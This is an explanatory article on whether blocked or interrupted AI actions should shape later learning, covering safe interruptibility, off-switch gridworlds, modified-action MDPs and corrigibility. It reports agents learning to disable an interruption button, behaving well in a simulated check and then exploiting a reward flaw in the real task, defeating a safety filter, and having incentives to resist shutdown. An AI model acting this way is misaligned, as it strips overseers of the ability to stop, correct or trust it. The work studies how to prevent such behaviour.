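# Whether a blocked decision should be allowed to change an AI system's effective policy

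## Blocked decisions, effective policies and what "inert" means

AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. They query databases, send messages, edit files and steer robots, and their developers often add a check that can block a chosen action before it happens. The check may be a short program, a second model or a person. A blocked action may have no further effect. But the refusal may also change what the system does later, because a developer trains on it, it stays in the text the system reads, it is saved to a memory, or it alters the rules of the check. Which of these effects people should allow is an open question.

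Reinforcement-learning theorists, builders of language-model agents and designers of audit logs have each dealt with parts of this question, mostly without a shared vocabulary. "Inert" is a convenient label for one possible answer, that a refusal should have no later effect, and is not the name of an established doctrine.

### A refused database query

*MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for testing systems made of several agents, traces one refusal stage by stage. A language model that needs a route proposes a call to a graph database. Before the call goes out, a governance layer checks its rules, finds that the tool needs an operator's confirmation, and pauses the run. The operator rejects the call. The software then closes the call without contacting the database, logs the rejection, and adds it to the material it will use to build the model's next input.

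The query is the *proposed action*. The *gate* is whatever checks a proposed action before it runs and can stop it, in this case the governance layer and the operator together. The *executed action* is what happens after the gate's verdict, which here is nothing. A *blocked decision* is a proposed action that the gate stops or replaces before it takes effect, and the *refusal record* is the stored trace of that decision (the proposal, the verdict, the reason and the time).

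A system's *standing policy* is everything lasting that shapes its later decisions: the model's weights, its instructions, its stored memory and the gate's rules. Its *effective policy* is the mapping from situations to executed actions that the standing policy produces. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) make nearly the same distinction for reinforcement learners. Their "virtual" policy is what the learner specifies, and their "empirical" policy is what the environment receives after any modification. The effective policy extends the empirical policy to systems that also have instructions and memories.

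Engineers of agent software distinguish between proposing an action and carrying it out. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), an agent may base a proposal on outdated information, but only an authoritative service can carry it out, after checking that the facts it depends on still hold. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, has a gate that permits, denies or defers actions. A deferred proposal is evaluated again when a signal such as an approval arrives, so a deferral is not yet a block. The gate also fails closed, meaning that it treats an action as denied if anything prevents it from producing a sound decision record. Some blocked decisions therefore contain no judgement of the action. Because an evaluator crash and a rule violation produce the same denial, anyone who plans to learn from denials should be concerned.

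### Four routes from a refusal to later behaviour

A refusal can leave the environment unchanged and still change what the agent does next. In one trace from *AgentEval* (2026), a study of agents in simulated tool environments, an agent tried to resolve a permission request under the wrong name. The environment refused, and fingerprints of its state before and after the attempt were identical. The agent then recovered, a step that a score based only on the final state would miss. Determining whether a block had an effect therefore requires looking at the agent's later behaviour.

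A block can affect later behaviour by four routes. In *weight updates*, a training algorithm treats the block as data and changes the model's parameters. The block can also enter the *working context*, the text a model reads during a task, as the refusal did in the database example. *Stored memory* carries a note about the refusal into later tasks. Finally, *the gate's rules* may change, so that future proposals face a different check even though the model is unchanged.

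These routes differ in how long their effects last and how many agents they affect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates an agent's internal state, which changes at every step, from its policy parameters, which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. A context disappears when the task ends, while weights and rules persist and may be shared by several agents. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a gate that uses a table of situation-action pairs that had turned out catastrophic. Once one agent had made a mistake, every agent that shared the table lost the action in that situation. The table holds mistakes that agents executed, not refusals. But if an operator's refusals were added to it, a single refusal by one person would block the action in that situation for every agent sharing the table.

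A designer can also close this last route by construction. In the formal model of *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), the gate's verdict depends only on the request and a read-only view of the gate's own state. Only the effects of allowed requests change that state, so a denied request does not affect later verdicts. This guarantee does not cover the AI model making the requests, which may still have the denial in its context.

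### Inertness as a comparison of two histories

A blocked decision is *inert* when the later effective policy is the same as if the decision and its record had never existed. Let h be a history that contains the blocked decision and its record, and let h′ be the same history with both removed. The block is inert when, for every later situation s and action a,

π_eff(a | s, h) = π_eff(a | s, h′).

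The comparison is between the history containing the block and h′, a history in which the agent never asked, rather than one in which the gate approved the request. Comparing the system before and after the block would not work, because a system training on thousands of other episodes will change regardless of what the gate does. Only the difference between the two histories is due to the block. The agent in the database example lacks its route in both histories, so that lack does not count against inertness, but a new reluctance to use the database would.

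"Situation" has to mean the task and the state of the world, not the text in the model's context window. A model with frozen weights always maps the same text to the same probabilities, so if the text were part of the situation, every refusal left in the context would count as inert by definition. When the text is excluded, a refusal in the context changes the effective policy for as long as the context lasts.

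### Four positions on what a refusal may change

The strictest position is that a blocked decision should have no effect on the system's effective policy. The system will then keep making the same proposal and the gate will have to keep stopping it, which is wasteful and leaves safety dependent on the gate. The advantage is that a *false block*, a block of an action that should have been allowed, prevents only that one action. False blocks can happen even when nothing malfunctions. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, ruled out actions that human rules of thumb advised against. This improved a paint-shop scheduler considerably, but they also found that overly restrictive rules can keep a learner from better solutions.

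A more permissive position lets the refusal affect the agent's behavior, but only until the current task ends. Some of this seems necessary, since an agent that does not know its query was never run may assume it returned nothing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that wraps a model and runs its tool calls, explains that when a safety check stops a reply, calls that have not started must not run, but an early read may already have run. The harness therefore has to tell the model which calls ran. It may also prompt the model, once, to continue without the refused part.

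One can also allow a blocked decision to have lasting effects after someone with authority reviews it. The reviewer reads the refusal record, discards the false blocks and outages, and decides whether anything in the standing policy should change. Shperberg and colleagues suggest a similar review for their table, which requires knowing which action caused a catastrophe. Where catastrophes are rare, they write, domain experts could work this out afterwards, as investigators do with aviation accidents. But a gate that refuses thousands of calls a day will produce more refusals than any panel of experts can review.

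The remaining position is automatic learning, in which every block updates weights, memory or rules as it occurs. The table of catastrophic actions shows the appeal of this approach, since the table guarantees that no agent repeats a recorded mistake. That guarantee assumes correct labels, a discrete environment and a table small enough to store. If a fallible gate supplied the labels, automatic learning would turn the gate's errors into lasting behaviour.

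A developer can take different positions on the four routes without contradiction, for example by letting refusals into the working context but keeping them out of the weights.

### What the learner needs to know about reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes an action and the environment returns a number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth about 0.86. The *value* of a situation is the return a learner can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

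*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction that raises expected return. The classic version, REINFORCE, uses the update

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the policy-gradient update into a step size α, an offset reward (the return G minus a *baseline* b), and a term for how the probability of the chosen action depends on each parameter. The update makes an action more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and affects only how much individual updates vary.

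*On-policy* methods learn from actions that the current policy selected. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that came from elsewhere, including human demonstrations. A gate blurs this distinction because the executed action may not be the one the policy selected. Whether an algorithm ignores a gate or adapts to it depends on the exact quantity the algorithm estimates. Langlois and Everitt showed that the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict which it will do.

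### Three actions and one forbidden choice

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, A, B and C, in a single situation. It gives each action a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gate forbids A. If the system draws again whenever it draws A, it executes B and C with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, as in a shielded learner, so the effective policy is 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

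The system proposes A, and the gate blocks it. If the block is inert, all these numbers stay as they are.

Suppose the training algorithm treats the block as a reward of −1 for A and takes one policy-gradient step, with step size 1 and no baseline. For a softmax policy, the derivative of log π(A) with respect to A's logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With respect to each other action's logit, it is minus that action's probability, so −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) applies the same formula to four equally likely actions with a reward of +1, and gets 0.75 for the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the rest. Here the reward of −1 flips the signs, so the logits of A, B and C change by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 0.303, 0.405 and 0.244, and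 dividing these by their sum, 0.953, gives the new policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without the gate, block inert | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Effective policy, block inert | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Policy without the gate, after one penalty | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Effective policy, after one penalty | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

(The third row sums to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The gate made no decision about B or C, but their relative probability has changed. B was 1.5 times as likely as C and is now about 1.66 times as likely. The average update also favours B, with or without a baseline. If B and C earn a reward of zero, averaging over every action the policy might have drawn gives updates of −0.25 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.10 for C, which favours B over C in the same proportion as the update from the single draw.

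Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern in language models and count it as a strength. When their method penalises a wrong token, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts towards tokens that were already likely. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with penalties for wrong answers raised its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 63.2% to 75.7%. PPO, a standard algorithm that also rewards right answers, reached 76.6%. So a shift among the permitted options can help a lot. But in that experiment a checker identified the wrong answers, and the model's second choices were often right. Neither condition is guaranteed when a gate blocks an action for a local reason or by mistake.

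If somebody removes the gate, the learner whose block was inert would choose A 50% of the time, and the penalised learner would choose it 32% of the time. Anyone who fears that the gate may fail will therefore prefer the penalised learner.

A variant of the example shows a gap in the definition. Suppose the update had lowered A's logit by 0.5 and left the other two alone. The effective policy would still be 0, 0.6 and 0.4, so the block would count as inert while the gate remained in place. If the gate were removed, A's share would be 38%. Anyone who calls a block inert therefore has to specify whether the claim also covers later changes to the gate.

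### From one situation to many

Huang and Ontañón tested removing the mask in a small strategy game where an agent gathers resources and many of its possible orders are invalid. They trained some agents with a mask that sets the probability of certain invalid choices to practically zero and sends no gradient to their logits. These agents reached a return of 40, which counted as solving the task, on all four map sizes. When the mask was removed after training, the average return fell to about 26 on the 10×10 map and 17 on the 24×24 map, where the agents gave about 150 orders per episode to units that were not valid choices. Other agents were trained with penalties for invalid orders, and they gave few such orders in most settings. On the smallest map, 4×4, agents that lost 0.01 per invalid order reached the full 40, while agents that lost 1 earned nothing. On the three larger maps, the penalised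 agents learned almost nothing except to avoid invalid orders. None of them averaged a return above 1, far below even the agents whose mask had been removed. Invalid orders in this game are useless but never dangerous, so these results are about learning, not safety.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how the failure happens. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so penalizing an action in one situation also affects its probability in others. In the paper's example, an agent is in a corridor with a staircase at the end. "Descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, and each update there lowers its probability. The probability also falls at the staircase, the one place where the agent needs the action, before the agent has reached it.

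They prove a bound for softmax policies whose logits are linear in a set of features. If n actions start out equally likely, an action's probability when it first becomes valid is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total suppression from all training steps so far. Actions that are rarely valid are suppressed most. The bound requires that the invalid action be worse than some valid alternative in every state the agent has visited, and that the features of the new state overlap with those of the visited ones. In the deep networks they measured, the correlation between such features ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

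If the same mechanism operates in a language-model agent, a penalty for one refused database query would make the agent less likely to query the database even when nobody would object. This is conjecture, since the experiments used the games Craftax and MiniHack, but it shows why inertness has to hold in every later situation, not only the one where the gate intervened.

Masking prevents the suppression, but the network never learns to tell when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore keep the mask during training and add a separate output that learns to predict it. Their agent scored 43.2 when deployed with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. The mask serves as a prediction target and does not enter the reward. It is still not inert in the strict sense, because training the predictor changes the internal features that the policy uses to choose actions.

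## Interrupted reinforcement learners that must not learn from the interruption

The mask in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game applied the same rule at every step, whereas a person supervising a robot intervenes only occasionally. A robot that learns while it works may come to treat those interventions as part of its task. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning algorithms avoid this.

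"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Carrying is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though the people who set the rewards wanted it to fetch boxes.

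If interruptions lower the return an agent learns to expect, the agent gains by preventing them. A robot that does this by staying indoors does little harm, but disabling its stop button would also make interruptions rarer, and a capable agent may prevent them in ways its supervisors would never accept. This is the incentive argument for keeping interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. It applies to both justified and mistaken interruptions, because both lower the return.

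Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the robot the correct reward function. An interruption then contains no information about what the task is, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring it. If the reward function might be wrong, an interruption could be evidence about what people want, and the case for ignoring it is weaker.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, where one might have expected an event in its environment. Their scheme has an initiation function I, an interruption policy π_INT and a sequence θ. I(h) is the probability that the history h calls for an interruption, and it equals 1 if, for example, the operator has just pressed the button. π_INT chooses the actions during the interruption, such as stepping back from a cliff edge. θ_t is the probability that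 the agent obeys at step t. The *interruption operator* turns any policy π into an interruptible one:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

Here π supplies the proposed action, and INT_θ(π) is the effective policy. The scheme is simpler than most gates because I depends on the agent's situation but not on the action it is about to take.

When θ_t is below 1, the agent sometimes continues even though the operator has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong accept this so that the agent can explore. If the operator always stopped it at the same spot, it would never find out what lies beyond. They therefore let θ_t start low and rise towards 1.

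In one of their schedules, the agent takes a random action with probability ε = c/√n on its nth visit to a situation and obeys a button press with probability θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. Even if the operator presses the button on every visit, a random action is carried out with probability cc′/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent eventually tries every action as often as it needs to, but the sum grows very slowly. With both constants at 1, the agent ignores one press in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth, and it carries out only about 14 random actions on average in a million visits. Lowering c′ reduces the ignored presses and the random actions carried out in the same proportion. Their other schedule uses the logarithm of the total number of steps, and with c′ = 1 the agent would still ignore about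 7% of presses after a million steps.

An ignored button press is tolerable when the robot is sorting boxes, but much harder to accept when the button protects against something irreversible. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the convergence guarantee.

Their definition of *safe interruptibility* concerns what the agent has learned after a long history of interruptions. It compares the return the agent would get from that point by following its learned policy π with the return it would get from the best possible policy, assuming nobody interrupts it again. In the strong version, π is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule with θ_t rising to 1 makes the difference between these returns go to zero. In the weak version, only the average of the difference over time has to go to zero.

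Inertness, as defined earlier, compares two histories and allows no difference at any time. Safe interruptibility is looser because it lets interruptions bias the agent as long as the bias eventually fades. But it also requires the agent to learn the best uninterrupted policy, which is why the button must sometimes fail to stop the agent. A developer who wants only inertness can let the gate block every time, but the agent may then never learn the value of what the gate forbids.

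### A short route and a long route

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. The long route earns a reward of 7. The short route leads to a crossing, where going ahead earns 10 and waiting earns 0, and either choice ends the episode. Half the time, an operator at the crossing forces the robot to wait. Future rewards are not discounted.

*Q-learning* keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action a in each situation s. After each step, with reward r and next situation s′, it updates one entry:

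Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

α is the step size, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. *Sarsa* uses the same rule but replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent executes next.

Suppose the log contains the executed action. Every record of going ahead then has a reward of 10, and every record of waiting has a reward of 0. Q-learning values the short route at 10, the value of the best action at the crossing, so the robot takes the short route. Sarsa values it at 5, the average over what happened at the crossing, so the robot takes the long route. If the interruption rate is p, Sarsa values the short route at 10(1 − p), and the robot switches to the long route once p exceeds 0.3.

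Suppose the values of the short route and of going ahead are both 10, α is 0.1, and the operator forces a single wait. Q-learning updates the value of waiting, which stays at 0, and leaves the other two values at 10. Sarsa lowers the value of the short route to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Sarsa needs only a small fix. In the version Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the agent computes its update using an a′ drawn from its own uninterrupted policy, whatever action the operator made it take. Under that policy the agent would go ahead at the crossing, so the short route is again worth 10.

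All of this depends on which action the log records. Suppose it records the proposed action instead. When the robot proposes to go ahead and the operator makes it wait, the log records going ahead with a reward of 0. Half of the records for going ahead are now like this, so the value of going ahead falls to 5. Q-learning takes the maximum of 5 and 0, which is 5, and the robot takes the long route.

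| Learner | Action in the log | Value of short route | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | executed | 10 | short |
| Safe Sarsa | executed | 10 | short |
| Sarsa | executed | 5 | long |
| Q-learning | proposed | 5 | long |

So whether an interruption affects the learned policy depends as much on the log as on the algorithm. With the same update rule and the same operator, one column in the log determines whether the robot learns to avoid the crossing.

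The robot that ignores the interruptions does worse by its own measure, earning 5 on average when the long route would have earned 7. If the operator will always be at the crossing, the robot's owner would probably prefer the long route. Similarly, Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to prepare for scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., so that these disrupt its tasks as little as possible. They expect this to need a different solution. The case for the short route is strongest when interruptions are temporary, or when the agent could avoid them in worse ways than by taking a detour.

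Even with the right log, interruptions can still change what a Q-learning agent learns, because each forced wait gives it real experience of waiting. If waiting had earned 12, the robot would have learned this from the forced waits and started waiting on its own. An interruption doesn't change the value of the action the operator prevented, but the agent learns from the replacement action as it would from a demonstration.

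### What the proofs assume

The proof for Q-learning requires bounded rewards and finitely many situations, each reachable from every other. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, which the schedules for ε and θ ensure. Under these conditions, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong version of the definition.

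Sarsa fails even the weak condition. In the proof, which uses a choice much like the fork, an agent can earn 1 per step by passing through a situation where it may be interrupted, or 0.9 per step by staying away. With a discount factor of 0.5, the uninterrupted optimum is worth 2 and staying away is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, passing through is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa settles on staying away. It then never enters the risky situation, and its value stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum.

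Some writers on AI risk expect a highly intelligent agent to resist shutdown, since shutdown would lower its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong answer with an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a program could simulate. It goes through a list of possible environments, takes the first one that fits its observations, and follows the best policy for it, with bursts of random exploration. This agent meets the weak version of the definition because it plans for a world without interruptions, however well it understands everything else. Intelligence alone therefore does not make an agent resist shutdown. Whether the agents that people build will plan in this way depends on how people train them.

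### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the incentive argument. An agent walks across a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps, so it loses about 100 points. A button off the direct path disables the interruption and takes only a few extra steps to reach, so an agent that maximizes only points should press it.

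"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two deep-learning agents, each trained for a million steps. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the interruption, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. This matched the theory, even though Rainbow uses a neural network and the proofs cover only agents that store their values in a table.

But Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after a change to its code made it learn from the action that the mechanism forced (up) instead of the one it had proposed (left). The choice between the two logs at the crossing is the same.

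Many Q-learning programs speed up learning by adding up the rewards of several steps before they use the value table. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because those extra steps reflect what the agent was made to do, not what it would have chosen. In the delivery example, a two-step return measured from the fork would include the forced wait, so Q-learning would value the short route at 5 even with a perfect log.

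Another of their gridworlds shows what can go wrong when an agent ignores interference as it learns. The agent can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to 50 points of gold. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the situation after drinking as if it could then walk straight to the gold, which it could hardly ever do. With Sarsa's update in place of Rainbow's, the agent learned to avoid the flask.

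An agent that does not account for an operator's interference may also fail to account for damage it does to itself. Leike and colleagues attribute this difference between agents to whether they use an off-policy method, such as Q-learning, or an on-policy one, such as Sarsa.

### Gates that inspect the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt revised this explanation with a more general model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of situations S, a set of actions A, probabilities P_S for the next situation, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. They add one more component,

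P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the environment receives action a in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without a gate, P_A(a | π, s) is simply π(a | s). Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are a special case. Because P_A takes the entire policy as its input, the model also covers an overseer who simulates what the agent would do elsewhere, or who looks inside the agent's network before letting it act.

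In this model, algorithms that learn the same policy without a gate learn different policies with one. *Evolution strategies* try out variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total return, so they look for the best policy given the gate, however it achieves that return. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if there were no gate. Sarsa's rule does not specify where the next action a′ should come from when the proposed and executed actions can differ, so it has two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* draws a′ from the agent's own policy and learns the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the executed action, so it accounts for the gate in later steps but ignores it in the current one.

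Virtual Sarsa is the counterexample to the older explanation because it is on-policy yet ignores the gate. Whether a method ignores the gate depends on which next action enters its value estimate.

The convergence proofs again need the agent to execute every action in every situation infinitely often. A gate can prevent this even with the usual random exploration, because it may veto the random actions too. Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. Langlois and Everitt describe a gate that intervenes only when the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. While the probability is below 1, that action looks best, so the agent moves towards always choosing it. Once the probability reaches 1, the gate replaces the action and another one looks better.

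They also distinguish two incentives to work against a gate. An *adversarial state incentive* can lead an agent to steer towards situations where the gate interferes less, as the delivery robot does on the long route and A2C did with the button. An *adversarial policy incentive* can lead it to shape its policy so that the gate lets the present action through, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. Evolution strategies have both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

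### An overseer with a simulator

In their main experiment, each of these incentives could affect the agent's behavior. The agent first chooses between doing a real task and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the real task, completing it properly gives a reward of 2 and exploiting the flaw gives 3. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

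Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average returns in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other place.

| Policy | Choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit (forced to abort) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit (forced to abort) | 0.6 |
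| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | real | complete | complete | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest return, which is also the one a supervisor should worry about most. The agent behaves well in the simulation, so the supervisor lets it proceed to the real task, where it exploits the flaw. Empirical Sarsa moved to the unsupervised location. The two algorithms that ignored the gate tried to cheat openly, and the supervisor stopped them every time they reached the real task.

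Langlois and Everitt argue that these last two agents are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. This adds to the incentive argument, because if blocks do not change what an agent proposes, its proposals remain good evidence of what it would do without the gate. Otherwise, fewer blocks could mean either that the agent has improved or that it has learned to get past the supervisor.

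However, none of the four algorithms found the honest policy. Inertness left the bad behaviour visible, which helps only if someone reviews the blocks and corrects the reward. Otherwise the agent would keep failing at the real task indefinitely.

The experiment has only three situations and a supervisor who never makes a mistake, so it shows what the algorithms can do but gives little evidence of how often such behaviour would arise in larger systems. Langlois and Everitt point to an earlier case in a more complex setting. Saunders and colleagues gave a learning agent a trained filter for dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated it.

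Langlois and Everitt also ran their four algorithms on versions of the two gridworlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off-switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between strategies in the off-switch gridworld, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed step size. No algorithm got both right, because each either accounted for interference in both gridworlds or ignored it in both.

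A designer could log the executed action when an operator intervenes and the proposed action when the agent is drunk. Q-learning would then treat the operator's interventions as outside the task and the whisky's effects as part of it, and behave well in both gridworlds. This requires the designer to know which modifications belong to the task. It also works only if the modification depends solely on the policy's choice in the current situation. The supervisor with the simulator responds to what the policy would do in other situations, so relabelling individual steps cannot make its response an ordinary feature of the environment.

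### Policy gradients do not share the guarantee

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE could easily be made safely interruptible. REINFORCE poses a difficulty because it updates the choice at the fork with the episode's total return G. Episodes on the short route return 10 or 0, averaging 5, while episodes on the long route return 7. The updates therefore push the robot towards the long route, whichever action the log records at the crossing, because G already includes the lost reward.

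A developer would have to change G itself to keep the interruption from affecting what the robot learns here. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue an interrupted episode in simulation. The robot would then receive the 10 points it would have earned by going ahead, and the short route would keep its value. This requires a simulator accurate enough to replace the part of the episode that the operator prevented.

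REINFORCE also behaves differently from the other methods that respond to a gate. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a choice among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a gate that favours actions the policy gives low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the first action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst action, which made the gate tend to execute the best, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, which was worse than ignoring the gate. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

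This matters for language models because PPO, the standard algorithm in the training experiment described earlier, is also a policy-gradient method. If an agent receives less reward in episodes where a gate stops a tool call, policy-gradient training should favour habits that lead to fewer stops, just as it led A2C to the button. This is an inference from the update rule. A large model shares parameters across many situations, so the tendency could be stronger or weaker than in a grid, and the learned habit could be harmless, such as asking for permission first.

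### When another agent gets the interruption

Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more by tailgating. Adam's car still obeys him, but he can no longer brake when snow makes it necessary.

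Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not fit several learners well because it refers to the best policy, and the best policy for one learner depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues look at single updates instead. Their *dynamic safe interruptibility* has two conditions. The agents must still try everything infinitely often while θ rises to 1. The probability of each possible new set of values, given the current values, the situation and the action, must not depend on θ.

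The second condition is close to inertness, since it concerns what the learner takes from each step as well as what it eventually learns. But it is weaker, because interruptions can still push agents into some situations more often than others, so that some values receive more updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may tip the agents towards one stable pattern of behaviour where several are possible.

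Agents that use a rule such as Q-learning meet the definition if they see every agent's executed actions, but may not if they see only their own. In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they choose the same. The second agent currently prefers 1, and its interruption policy also plays 1. If the first agent plays 0, it earns a point only when the second explores, picks 0 and is not interrupted, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With an exploration rate ε of 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% when the interruption probability θ is 0.9. The first agent cannot tell that its partner is being interrupted, so it learns a lower value for 0 than it would have without interruptions.

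Their remedy is to tell every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and to delete those steps before learning. This restores the guarantee, but only because their model assumes that interruptions depend on the situation and the actions and are otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories can itself introduce a bias. Suppose the operator at the delivery crossing steps in only when she sees a fallen crate that the robot's sensors miss. If the developers delete those episodes, the crossing is always clear in the remaining data, and the robot learns nothing about crates. Real supervisors usually intervene because they have noticed something, so this kind of bias is likely to be the norm.

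### An indifferent agent has no reason to repair the button

MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presented Orseau and Armstrong's result as a new approach to corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced that term to describe an agent that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts once, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. If they have not pressed it, the agent gets the utility of its normal task. If they have, it gets a fixed amount of utility for shutting down. They prove that if this amount is too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep the programmers from pressing the button. An amount that is too high leads the agent to give up some utility to get them to press it, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. In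 their simple model, they avoid both problems by setting the amount equal to the best the agent could achieve without the button.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a payment x whenever the operator makes it wait, so that the short route is worth 5 + x/2. With a payment of 4, the two routes are equally good, but the robot would still gain by getting rid of the operator. With a payment of 20, the short route is worth 15, and the robot would gain more if the operator stopped it every time. With a payment of 10, the robot gets 10 whether or not it is stopped, so it is indifferent to being stopped. Q-learning with the right log reaches the same indifference without any payment, because interruptions do not affect its values for the actions they prevent.

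Soares and colleagues want more than indifference from a corrigible agent. They also expect it to repair safety measures that break, or at least to tell its programmers. Suppose the wire to the stop button has frayed. The short route is worth 10 to the robot whether or not the button works, but mending the wire would reduce that to 9.9, so the robot does nothing. If removing the wire left the robot 0.1 better off, it would remove the wire.

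The off-switch gridworld has the same weakness. Rainbow stayed away from the button that disables interruptions, but that button was off the direct path, and reaching it took extra steps. Had it been on the shortest route, an agent that ignores interruptions would have walked over it and disabled them, even with no incentive to avoid them. Good results in that test are therefore evidence that an agent does not seek to disable its off-switch, but not that it will preserve one.

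Other work makes the missing requirement part of the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference* asks for an AI that neither causes nor prevents its button being pressed and that also wants to preserve the button, even if the AI can modify itself. It describes this as an open problem. *The Shutdown Problem* asks for a useful agent that leaves the button working and under human control, and proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. An indifferent agent starts to prefer one option as soon as that option becomes slightly better, which is how a saving of 0.1 could lead the robot to disable its stop button. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of them improves slightly. This might keep the robot from removing the wire, but it does not by itself give the robot a reason to accept a loss in order to make a repair.

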